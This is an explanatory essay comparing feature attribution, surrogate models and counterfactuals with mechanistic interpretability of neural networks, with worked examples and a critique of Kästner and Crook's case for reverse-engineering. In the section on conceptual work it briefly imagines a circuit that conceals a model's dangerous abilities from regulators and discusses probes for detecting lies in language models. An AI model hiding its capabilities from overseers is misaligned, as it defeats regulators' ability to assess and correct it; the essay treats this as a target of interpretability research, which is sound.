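# Reverse-engineering neural networks or explaining their outputs: costs, benefits and risks compared

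## Two ways to explain a trained neural network

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that aims to make opaque AI systems understandable to the people who build, use or regulate them and to the people they affect. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training rather than rules written by a programmer. Researchers can explain such a network in two broad ways. They can apply a ready-made method to a particular decision and get, for instance, a ranking of the facts that counted towards refusing a loan. Or they can try to work out what the network's internal parts do and test their account by experiment.

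Here, "output-explaining methods" refers to the ready-made methods being compared: feature attribution, surrogate models and counterfactual explanations. The experimental work on internal parts is called mechanistic interpretability (MI). Its strategy, which philosophers call mechanistic discovery, is to split a behaviour into sub-functions, locate them in the network, and test the account by intervention or reconstruction.

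### Weights, activations and opacity

A network passes its input through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a list of offsets, and applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. Each entry of a layer's output is the activation of one unit, or neuron. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations vary with the input.

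During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. Nobody decides what a given unit is for. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Anyone who has the file can print every weight and, for any input, every activation, so nothing in the network is hidden. But a weight of 0.37 between two units means nothing until one knows what those units respond to, and that depends on many other weights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe the internal state as possibly millions of variables in a web of dependent behaviours, and think it extremely hard to convey this to a layperson in a form that helps them reason.

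Explaining a network by writing down the meaning of each unit mostly fails because many units are polysemantic. Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so each feature is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many features.

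### Explaining outputs

Feature attribution scores each input feature, such as an applicant's income, a word or a pixel, by its share in one output. The obvious score is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the output $f$ changes as feature $i$ changes and the others stay fixed. But the gradient can be zero even for a feature that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, whose output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

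Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the input receives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole change in the output. In general, the inputs' shares sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that each explanation takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

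Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is how to divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the features are the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $v(S)$ be the network's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join:

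$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

A network usually cannot run with an input missing, so researchers must decide how to represent an absent feature. The simplest choice is to set it to a fixed baseline value. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) compare this with two kinds of averaging, either over reference values for the absent features or over the inputs that are likely given the features present. The two averages agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, which real features such as income and postcode seldom are. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report theirs.

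Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the popular method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which handles missing features by averaging the model's output over likely inputs. They also proved that, once the treatment of missing features is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that sum to the output, give nothing to a missing feature, and never lower a feature's share when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number of model runs needed for an exact calculation doubles with each added feature, so software normally estimates the values. Kernel SHAP, one of the estimators in the same paper, uses a weighted linear regression.

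Even with this kind of uniqueness, two respectable methods can disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the entire output to $x_1$, the smaller number, while Shapley values split it evenly between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

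Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every possible input must receive the same attributions, however differently they are built. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy this rule. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* and *DeepLIFT*, which pass credit backwards through the layers, break it. Their critics consider this a defect because, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the scores may then carry information about the architecture. Attributions that satisfy the rule therefore leave out, by design, how the network is built internally, which is what mechanistic researchers want to find.

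A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either near one input or overall. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which works near one input. The procedure first rewrites the input as a list of parts that can be on or off, such as the words of an email or the patches of a photograph. It then switches parts off at random to make thousands of variants, runs the network on each one, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results, with more weight on the variants that resemble the original:

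$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

$z$ is a variant and $z'$ is its on/off description. $G$ is the family of simple models allowed, usually linear ones. $D$ measures distance, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood that counts as "near". The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, which for text means capping the number of words in the explanation.

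LIME can expose a bad model with little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a laptop, explaining a prediction took under three seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for a large image network of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits of the method. A list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate.

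A counterfactual explanation names some variables, their actual values, and other values that would have produced a different result with everything else held constant. It does not include shares or weights. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. Ideally the explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the result, although several different changes may help a person more, since people can change only some facts about themselves. Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the system's internal logic.

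### Looking inside

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify the parts of a trained network, what each does and how they produce its behaviour together. Barez and colleagues require an analysis to examine the network's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them, although researchers disagree about which methods count as mechanistic interpretability. The work usually follows a cycle that Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* as decomposition, description and validation. Researchers divide the network into parts, hypothesise what each part does, and test the hypothesis against the network's behaviour. If the test fails, they revise the parts or the hypothesis and begin again.

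The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they contain particular information. A researcher might run thousands of sentences through a language model, record the activations $a$ at one layer, label each sentence as past tense or not, and fit a formula such as $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)})$ to predict the label. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the layer contains information about tense, though later layers may not use it.

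Researchers have to change a model's internal activations to find out whether the model uses them. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run to see whether the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher stores an activation from the Colosseum run, substitutes it for the corresponding activation in the Eiffel Tower run, and checks whether "Rome" becomes more likely. Repeating this for different parts of the model shows which activations affect the answer. Sawant and Krejčí point to TransformerLens, an open-source library originally developed by Neel Nanda, as a practical tool for storing and overwriting activations in models such as the GPT-2 family.

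A circuit is a subgraph of a network that carries out an identifiable function. The standard example involves attention heads, components of a language model that move information from one position in a text to another. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, an attention head called an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Aunt" and copies it forward, so the model is likely to predict "Sally" next. The head relies on information from earlier layers, so the circuit also includes the parts of those layers that supply it.

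Polysemantic units get in the way of all this, since a circuit diagram made of units with jumbled meanings explains little. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better parts. It is an auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few learned features from a large dictionary. In its basic form it computes feature strengths $c$ from an activation vector $a$, rebuilds the vector as $\hat{a}$, and learns by minimising a loss with two terms:

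$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d c + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |c_j|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second pushes most feature strengths to zero, so only a few dictionary entries are active for any one input. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it. SAEs have yielded millions of features from large language models. Barez and colleagues caution that many of these may be illusory or play no causal role, so even a well-named feature still needs to be tested by intervention.

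### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the approaches differ. It has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, hidden units $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and output $h_1 - 2h_2$. When each input is either 0 or 1, the network outputs 1 only if exactly one input is 1. The last column of the table gives the predictions of a linear surrogate fitted with equal weight to the first four rows.

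| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

For the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it after $x_2$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, and by symmetry $x_2$ also gets zero. Integrated gradients give the same result, because the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and −1 along the second. The zeros are arithmetically correct, since the output equals the baseline output and there is no difference to divide between the inputs. Both inputs still matter, because switching off either one changes the output, so it would be a serious mistake to read the zeros as showing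 that they don't.

The surrogate also fails. Turning on one input raises the output and turning on the second lowers it again, so the best linear fit to the four corners is flat at 0.5 and misses each by 0.5. However, equal weighting puts LIME at a disadvantage here. With nearly all the weight on (1, 1) and its two neighbours, the fit approaches $2 - x_1 - x_2$, which is correct for those three corners but gives 2 at (0, 0), where the network gives 0. Ribeiro and colleagues also recommend measuring the misfit and showing it to the user, which would give a clear warning in the equal-weight case.

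A counterfactual works well for this input. The output was 0, but it would have been 1 if $x_1$ had been 0 and $x_2$ had stayed the same. This statement is true, short and useful, as is the matching one about $x_2$. However, each explains only this decision and gives no general rule for working out others.

The mechanistic account starts from the hidden units. On ordinary inputs, $h_1$ equals the number of inputs that are on, $h_2$ equals any excess over one, and the output subtracts twice that excess from the count. A probe would show that $h_2$ alone separates (1, 1) from the other three corners. Patching tests whether the network uses $h_2$. Replacing $h_2$ in the run on (1, 1) with its value of 0 from the run on (1, 0) changes the output from 0 to 2, the count with nothing subtracted. The account also predicts outputs for untried inputs. At (3, 0) the count is 3 and the excess is 2, so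 it predicts $3 - 4 = -1$, which matches the network's output, while the flat surrogate still predicts 0.5.

A different network has hidden units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and outputs their sum. It agrees with the original on all four corners, so the Shapley values at (1, 1), the surrogate and the counterfactuals, which depend only on those corners, are identical too. Yet at (3, 0) this network outputs 3. Barez and colleagues make the general point that models with the same behaviour on a test set may compute it in radically different ways, one of them robust and another brittle. Running both networks on (3, 0) would have been an easier way to find the difference if one had already thought of that input, but the description of the hidden units gives a reason to try it.

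This example does not settle anything about real systems. It uses a function that linear models are known to fit badly, and a person chose the weights already knowing what each unit was for. Each hidden unit has one role, so there was no need for a sparse autoencoder, and the reverse-engineering took a few lines of arithmetic. In a large model the relevant computation may run through many components, and researchers may find one pathway without knowing how many others contribute. Barez and colleagues note that most current circuit-discovery methods explain how a model produces a single token (a word or piece of a word), while the behaviour of interest often spans many tokens. Even researchers who identify a mechanism correctly may not be able to control the behaviour it produces.

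### Resources, payoffs and risks

A comparison of the two approaches has to consider both the resources an explanation requires and its benefits. The resources include computing power, researchers' time, access to the weights, and the time it takes to get an answer. Barez and colleagues judge mechanistic methods demanding on most of these counts and recommend them as a complement to lighter methods. An explanation is beneficial when it lets people do something they could not do before, such as predict behaviour on new inputs, find and repair a fault, or contest a decision. The newsgroup classifier shows that a method requiring few resources can have a large benefit.

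A risk is a way an explanation can leave people worse off than having none. People can believe a false explanation, or draw a wrong conclusion from a true one, as can happen with the two zeros. Sawant and Krejčí report that users often trust LIME and SHAP too much. Mechanistic work has a similar risk, because a partial circuit that has passed some tests can make people falsely confident about parts of the network that nobody has examined.

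## The philosophical argument for paying the higher price

Reverse-engineering a network usually takes far more work than running an output-explaining method on it, so anyone who recommends it has to explain what the extra work achieves. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that reverse-engineering can show how a trained system works as a whole. They think output-explaining methods cannot do this, even in combination, and that society needs this kind of understanding before it can safely use AI where mistakes would be grave. Both are philosophers, and they illustrate the argument with two published investigations of image-recognition networks rather than their own experiments.

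### Many methods and no picture of the whole

The argument starts from a definition of opacity that Kästner and Crook base on the work of the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A system is opaque to someone who doesn't know its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the robust patterns that underlie or maintain its behaviour and matter for what that person is trying to find out. A refused loan applicant may want to know what to change, while an engineer wants to know how the same program will treat applicants unlike any in its training data. An explanation can remove the opacity for the applicant without reducing it for the engineer. On this view, any information that removes opacity counts as an explanation, and when little is at stake, people may need to know few of these elements.

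Most XAI research follows what Kästner and Crook call a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers develop a range of methods, identify the situations in which people need explanations, and match methods to situations. Kästner and Crook credit this strategy with successes. LIME has helped people judge which of two rival classifiers is better, and Kästner and Crook consider counterfactual explanations crucial to people's agency when algorithms make decisions about them. They also agree with the strategy's premise that no single method can suit every person and system.

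They object that each method picks up only one kind of information, just as an EEG records electrical potentials in the brain but reveals nothing about its structure. The results of separate methods also stay unconnected unless somebody plans the work so that one result bears on the next. In their view, this coordination sets MI apart, rather than any particular tool. A mechanistic researcher may well use feature attribution, but as one step in a series of experiments meant to support a hypothesis and rule out its rivals.

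This makes Kästner and Crook's central claim true partly by definition. If a team worked out how a network operates by combining attributions, surrogates and counterfactuals in a planned series of experiments, Kästner and Crook would have to call that mechanistic interpretability, so nothing the team found could count in favour of divide-and-conquer. The substantive part of the claim is that people who apply the methods one at a time, as most now do, will not discover the network's internal organisation. That seems right, at least for methods that satisfy implementation invariance and so ignore how a network is built.

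They also distinguish "holistic" from "global" explanation, because "global" is already used in the XAI literature for methods that give information about a whole model instead of a single decision. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a model's average output changes as one feature varies, such as how predicted default risk changes with income. It leaves out the model's parts and how they interact. A holistic explanation would capture the entire functional structure of the trained model, usually in diagrams with accompanying text. Kästner and Crook grant that an idealised global method could produce one, but say that no existing method comes close.

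### Labels that misled an image model

The philosophical argument for reverse-engineering neural networks is based on safety. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the human overseers of a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, and intervene. Developers can test a system before release, but there are usually too many possible inputs to test them all, so the system may still fail unpredictably on a new one.

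Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied a given image on the internet. Researchers found that when they stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that nobody would have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing, and that a heatmap highlighting the label would not have explained why the model relied on the writing rather than the fruit. Researchers found the explanation by systematically studying the network's internals, where they discovered high-level neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it. Once they knew about these neurons, they could easily explain the error and predict what CLIP would do with other labelled objects. Nobody depends on CLIP where lives are at stake, but Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine an airport weapons scanner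 with a similar weakness.

The case is good evidence that looking inside a network can make an odd mistake intelligible, but weaker evidence that methods that take less work would have failed. A user who saw a heatmap concentrated on a paper label would already know that something was wrong, much as the word "Posting" revealed a problem with the newsgroup classifier. By trying a few more labels, the user could then predict the error without examining any neurons. The neurons do add a reason to expect the same error with untested words and objects. Kästner and Crook leave it unclear whether the researchers discovered the neurons before or after they thought of using labels. This matters for the airport, where an inspector would much rather have a method that uncovers unknown failures than one that explains failures already found.

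### A curve detector rebuilt by hand

Their main case is an investigation of the image classifier InceptionV1 that Chris Olah and colleagues published in the online journal *Distill*. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means its layers consist of small filters that slide across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, and later layers combine the responses of earlier ones to detect more complex patterns.

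Olah's team began with feature visualisation, a technique that generates an image to activate a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. They made these images for the neurons in the first five convolutional layers, labelled what each neuron seemed to respond to, and sorted the neurons into families, such as line, colour contrast or curve detectors. Then they traced the curve detectors' connections back towards the input, layer by layer, using other tools to display the weights. They also found recurring arrangements, including many sets of neurons that detected the same shape at different angles.

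The earliest filters in the circuit respond to fine stripes at a particular angle. Later neurons combine these into rudimentary lines, others build lines and early curves out of those, and the curve detectors combine the lines and early curves. The circuit uses more than 50,000 parameters, yet the team could describe its algorithm in a few English sentences.

A researcher who expects curves will tend to see them in generated images, so the team also showed the neurons natural photographs to check that they responded to real curves. The neurons might still have been responding only to a limited set of curved objects, rather than to curves in general. To rule this out, the team used artificial stimuli and found that the neurons responded to a curve whatever its colour and whether or not the shape was filled in.

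For the last test, one member of the team reconstructed the circuit by setting a network's weights by hand, following the account they had worked out. The team then gave identical stimuli to the handmade circuit and to InceptionV1, and the responses were very similar. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, meaning that the data fit the hypothesis and probably would not have fit so well if it were false.

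How severe it was depends on what the team compared. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate two things that researchers call faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. If the explanation $E$ predicts activations $s_i$ at layer $i$, and the model $M$ actually produces activations $x_i$, then explanatory faithfulness requires

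$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i, \text{ for inputs drawn from the distribution } D.$$

The handmade and trained curve detectors respond similarly, which establishes behavioural faithfulness for the circuit. This is better evidence than agreement between two black boxes, because the handmade version copies a structure that the team had traced in the trained weights. Still, it shows only that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves, not that the trained circuit does nothing else.

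The larger difficulty is that the case covers so little of the network. Rabiza (2024) reports in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that the team explained a family of 10 curve-detecting neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, which has 22 layers and between 5 and 6 million parameters. The circuit contains about one per cent of the parameters. Nobody could use an account of curve detection to predict when InceptionV1 will mistake one animal for another, because that depends on what the later layers do with the curves. The explanation is not holistic by Kästner and Crook's own definition, but it is a good example of what they more modestly call a proof of principle that a fine-grained account of a complex network is possible.

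### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a more exact definition than "coordinated research". An explanation counts as mechanistic if it meets four conditions. First, it must be about the network itself rather than the surrounding software that writes prompts, supplies tools or picks words from the network's output. Second, it must refer to things that exist in the network. Third, it must trace the causes step by step without gaps; a correlation is not enough. Fourth, it must be falsifiable. A LIME surrogate fails the second condition because its weights belong to a separate model fitted to approximate the network's outputs. A probe on its own fails the third.

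The definition rests on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network that generalises already contains an implicit explanation of its outputs, in the form of internal computations, and that the researcher's task is to extract it. They hold this view because training data inherit regularities from the world, and a network generalises by learning some of them. They add that some networks have only memorised answers or rely on bundles of faulty rules of thumb. A correct mechanistic account of such a network might be long, untidy and of little use for prediction.

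Rabiza argues along similar lines to Kästner and Crook and reaches similar conclusions. He borrows from the philosophy of biology the idea that scientists explain why something happens by explaining how, and describes the same strategy of decomposing a behaviour, locating its sub-functions in the network and rebuilding it. He also asks whether a neural network is a mechanism at all, a question Kästner and Crook don't address. On strict accounts, a mechanistic explanation must include every causally relevant part, including the physical ones, but a network is a mathematical object that can run on many kinds of chip. Rabiza therefore treats mechanistic accounts of networks as "sketches" that deliberately omit the hardware. This omission is harmless for most questions about an algorithm's decisions, though he mentions the processing speed of a self-driving car as an exception.

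His second case, after the curve detectors, comes from the AI company Anthropic, where researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the only layer of neurons in a small language model. They decomposed its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The training for this one layer used activations from 8 billion data points.

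In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the hope of finding one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the real one. Williams and colleagues argue that, similarly, a division of a network is good if it helps people understand causes, predict and intervene, and that different purposes may call for different divisions. For this reason, they think the field can dismiss the charge of reductionism, which Hendrycks and Hiscott make as part of a wider objection about complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that a good explanation depends on what its user wants to do with it, and they point out that the tools have assumptions built in. For example, someone who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are linear and that few are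 active at once.

If this is right, it narrows the contrast Kästner and Crook rely on between mechanistic explanations and explanations tailored to particular contexts. Mechanistic explanations are also tailored if the right decomposition depends on whether one wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. An explanation made for one purpose may then need substantial rework for another, in which case the research will serve fewer uses than they hope.

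Williams and colleagues also show that the work includes clarifying concepts, a task Kästner and Crook do not list. The word "feature", for example, sometimes means a pattern of activation inside the model and sometimes the thing in the world that the pattern represents, and researchers who confuse the two end up answering different questions. Lie detection is an example that took more work. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes often pick up features that only correlate with truth in the training data and do not generalise well. They also argued that a state is a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and, by intervening on the activations, made models treat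 false statements as true and true ones as false. Their result is much stronger, but it took three rounds of work by different groups.

A developer who has correctly identified a mechanism must still decide what to do about it. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that suppress information: one conceals dangerous abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third declines to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. An interpretability method might flag all three as deceptive, but it takes ethical judgement to see that only the first should be removed.

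### Conceded costs and claimed benefits

Kästner and Crook acknowledge that the approach demands extensive technical knowledge, scientific skill, money and time, and that researchers may need several attempts before an explanation becomes stable. They expect it usually to require much more money and labour than developing an XAI method and applying it in a well-defined context, and they allow that it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. They would keep the older methods, which they see as complementary.

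They give no figures for how many people worked on the curve circuit, how long it took, what the computing cost, or how the effort would grow with the size of the model. Without these figures, a reader who accepts every step of the argument still can't tell whether a hospital, a regulator or an AI company should pay for reverse-engineering.

They claim several benefits. Understanding how a network's parts work together should let experts predict its behaviour in new situations and control it with targeted interventions, which should make systems safer. It should also support trust, because laypeople often trust a technology because they believe someone understands it deeply. It should help science, where networks predict protein folding or neural activity very well but give researchers little insight into either. If researchers recovered what such a network had learned, they might rebuild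 it as a transparent model. Finally, it should help settle disputes about whether language models have knowledge or represent the world, since the answers depend partly on what happens inside the models.

These benefits require different degrees of success. A scientist can learn something from one recovered mechanism, even if the rest of the network stays obscure. An inspector who has to declare a system safe must also worry about the parts that nobody has examined, so explaining half of a network, for example, provides much less than half the safety benefit of explaining all of it. The argument from trust is the most delicate, because the public is reassured by believing that experts understand the system, and an impressive diagram of a small circuit could create that belief even if the experts do not understand the system.

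The comparison as a whole is also lopsided, because it judges XAI methods one at a time, as people use them now and with their known defects, but judges mechanistic research as it would be if it succeeded. The gains in prediction and control that Kästner and Crook describe depend on the research being "effective" and the explanations being of sufficiently high quality. They set aside the idealised global method because nobody has built one. By the same test, one should set aside a complete mechanistic account of a large model and compare the curve circuit with the best that LIME and counterfactuals have achieved. The curve circuit is then the deeper explanation, but LIME and counterfactuals have a longer record of helping people make decisions.

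### Six objections

Kästner and Crook briefly answer six objections. One is that large models are too complex. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, too many for anyone to study one by one. They reply that researchers can instead look for patterns, which may involve many parameters and recur many times, as the curve detectors recur at different angles. They add that software may do some of the searching, and that a fairly abstract description is enough for some purposes. This is a good answer to the objection about size, but a person who settles for an abstract description of part of a model has given up on holistic explanation.

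Rabiza favours the same approach but is more pessimistic here. He thinks it may be impossible in practice to describe all the components of a real network and how they are organised, and that the best one can hope for may be to find small, localised mechanisms of the kind neuroscientists study. He also warns that understanding each part does not guarantee understanding the overall algorithm, and that users without technical training may not understand the explanations. Anthropic's study used a one-layer model, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers. Researchers have since found millions of features in larger models, but finding them does not yet explain how they work together.

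Another worry is that people lack the concepts to describe what networks do. Kästner and Crook answer that scientists form new concepts all the time, and that Olah's team borrowed the idea of recurring network motifs from systems biology. They conclude that MI is "at least worth attempting", and their reply supports nothing stronger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people may be able to learn some of the machine concepts they don't yet understand, given good explanations and effort, but that others may be "alien", meaning that no translation would make them comprehensible to humans. If alien concepts are important to a model's behaviour, interpretability research fails however well funded it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name Explanatory Optimism for the conjecture that humans can understand all, or at least most, of what is important in such a system. They consider the weaker version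 a precondition for the field, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for its truth.

Critics also point out that biologists, whose methods MI imitates, still do not understand the brain after decades of effort. The reply is that networks are far easier to experiment on. Researchers know a network's architecture, training data and every weight, can perform any intervention with perfect precision, and can design future networks to be easier to study. This is the strongest of the six replies for people who have that access, but many who must rely on commercial models do not. The reply is also weaker than it seems, because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, complete knowledge of every component has so far failed to produce an understanding of the whole. The bottleneck is therefore interpretation more than measurement. Designing networks to be easier to study is also a step towards Rudin's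 alternative of building interpretable models from the start.

The deepest objection is that networks may not divide into parts with distinct functions. Kästner and Crook agree that functions need not map onto single neurons or layers, but reply that the relevant parts can be spread out and that decomposability comes in degrees. They say only a serious attempt can show how decomposable a given network is. The debate is older in the philosophy of biology. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that decomposition and localisation define mechanistic explanation, and that some successful explanations in systems neuroscience violate both. If they are right, mechanists must either admit counterexamples or stretch the meaning of "mechanistic" to cover them.

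A follow-up chapter, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, attributes the failures to context and to constraints that act on a system as a whole. It then poses a dilemma. If mechanistic explanation requires decomposition and localisation, the mechanists' philosophy is often false of complex living systems. If it doesn't require them, the term could cover any careful scientific work and lose its meaning. Kästner and Crook lean towards the broad reading. They count representation engineering, which looks for high-level concepts in a model's activations, as mechanistic interpretability, although its inventors present it as an alternative. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that critics of mechanistic explanation in neuroscience may have a point about neural networks too, and say much depends on how broadly one defines a mechanism.

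None of this proves that networks resist decomposition, and the curve circuit shows that some parts of some networks can be decomposed. But when researchers follow the advice to try and see, and an attempt fails, they cannot tell from the failure alone whether they chose the wrong parts or there were no suitable parts to find. A research programme could therefore keep spending on new attempts for a long time. Rabiza suggests keeping other options open, such as explanations based on the overall pattern of connections in a network, which do not depend on separating it into functional parts.

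A more practical objection is that companies produce new models faster than anyone can reverse-engineer them. Kästner and Crook reply that the work may be worth the effort if society cannot otherwise use AI safely in high-stakes settings. This holds only if the work does make such use safe, which is disputed. They also expect findings to carry over from one model to another, because systems that do the same complex task efficiently should converge on similar solutions and because developers increasingly choose similar architectures. This is plausible but needs testing. They also suggest that slowness could be an advantage, since a legal requirement for some degree of mechanistic explanation would give democratic institutions time to react. But any other slow requirement would give them time too, so this is an argument for delay rather than for reverse-engineering in particular.

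The remaining objection is that MI will not predict how AI systems behave in society, where they meet people and situations that no laboratory reproduces. Kästner and Crook accept that MI cannot predict all the effects of a deployment, but argue that it generalises better than divide-and-conquer and offers ways to intervene afterwards. This is their weakest reply. They give no evidence from any deployed system that MI generalises better, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to doubt it: mechanistic explanations concern only the model, whereas people deal with a system in which the model may search the web, use tools or work with other models. Such a system can have properties that analysing a single model would not explain. For many deployments the natural alternative is to observe the whole system closely in use, and Kästner and Crook do not compare MI with that.

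## What mathematics says about the cost and limits of explanation

For both approaches, researchers have proved results about how the amount of computation grows with the size of the model, and about whether an explanation contains enough information to answer a particular question. Mathematics cannot supply the figures for money and labour that are missing from Kästner and Crook's argument, because those depend on how real projects go.

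Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. #P-hard problems are defined similarly, but for counting solutions, and are at least as difficult. Most experts believe neither kind has a polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

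These are worst-case notions. If the experts are right, no algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but one may still be fast on nearly all the instances that arise in practice.

### The price of an exact Shapley value

Calculating an exact Shapley value directly from the formula requires the model's output for each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features, or about a thousand subsets for 10 features and about a billion for 30. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) showed that whether a faster method exists depends on the model and the assumptions made about the data.

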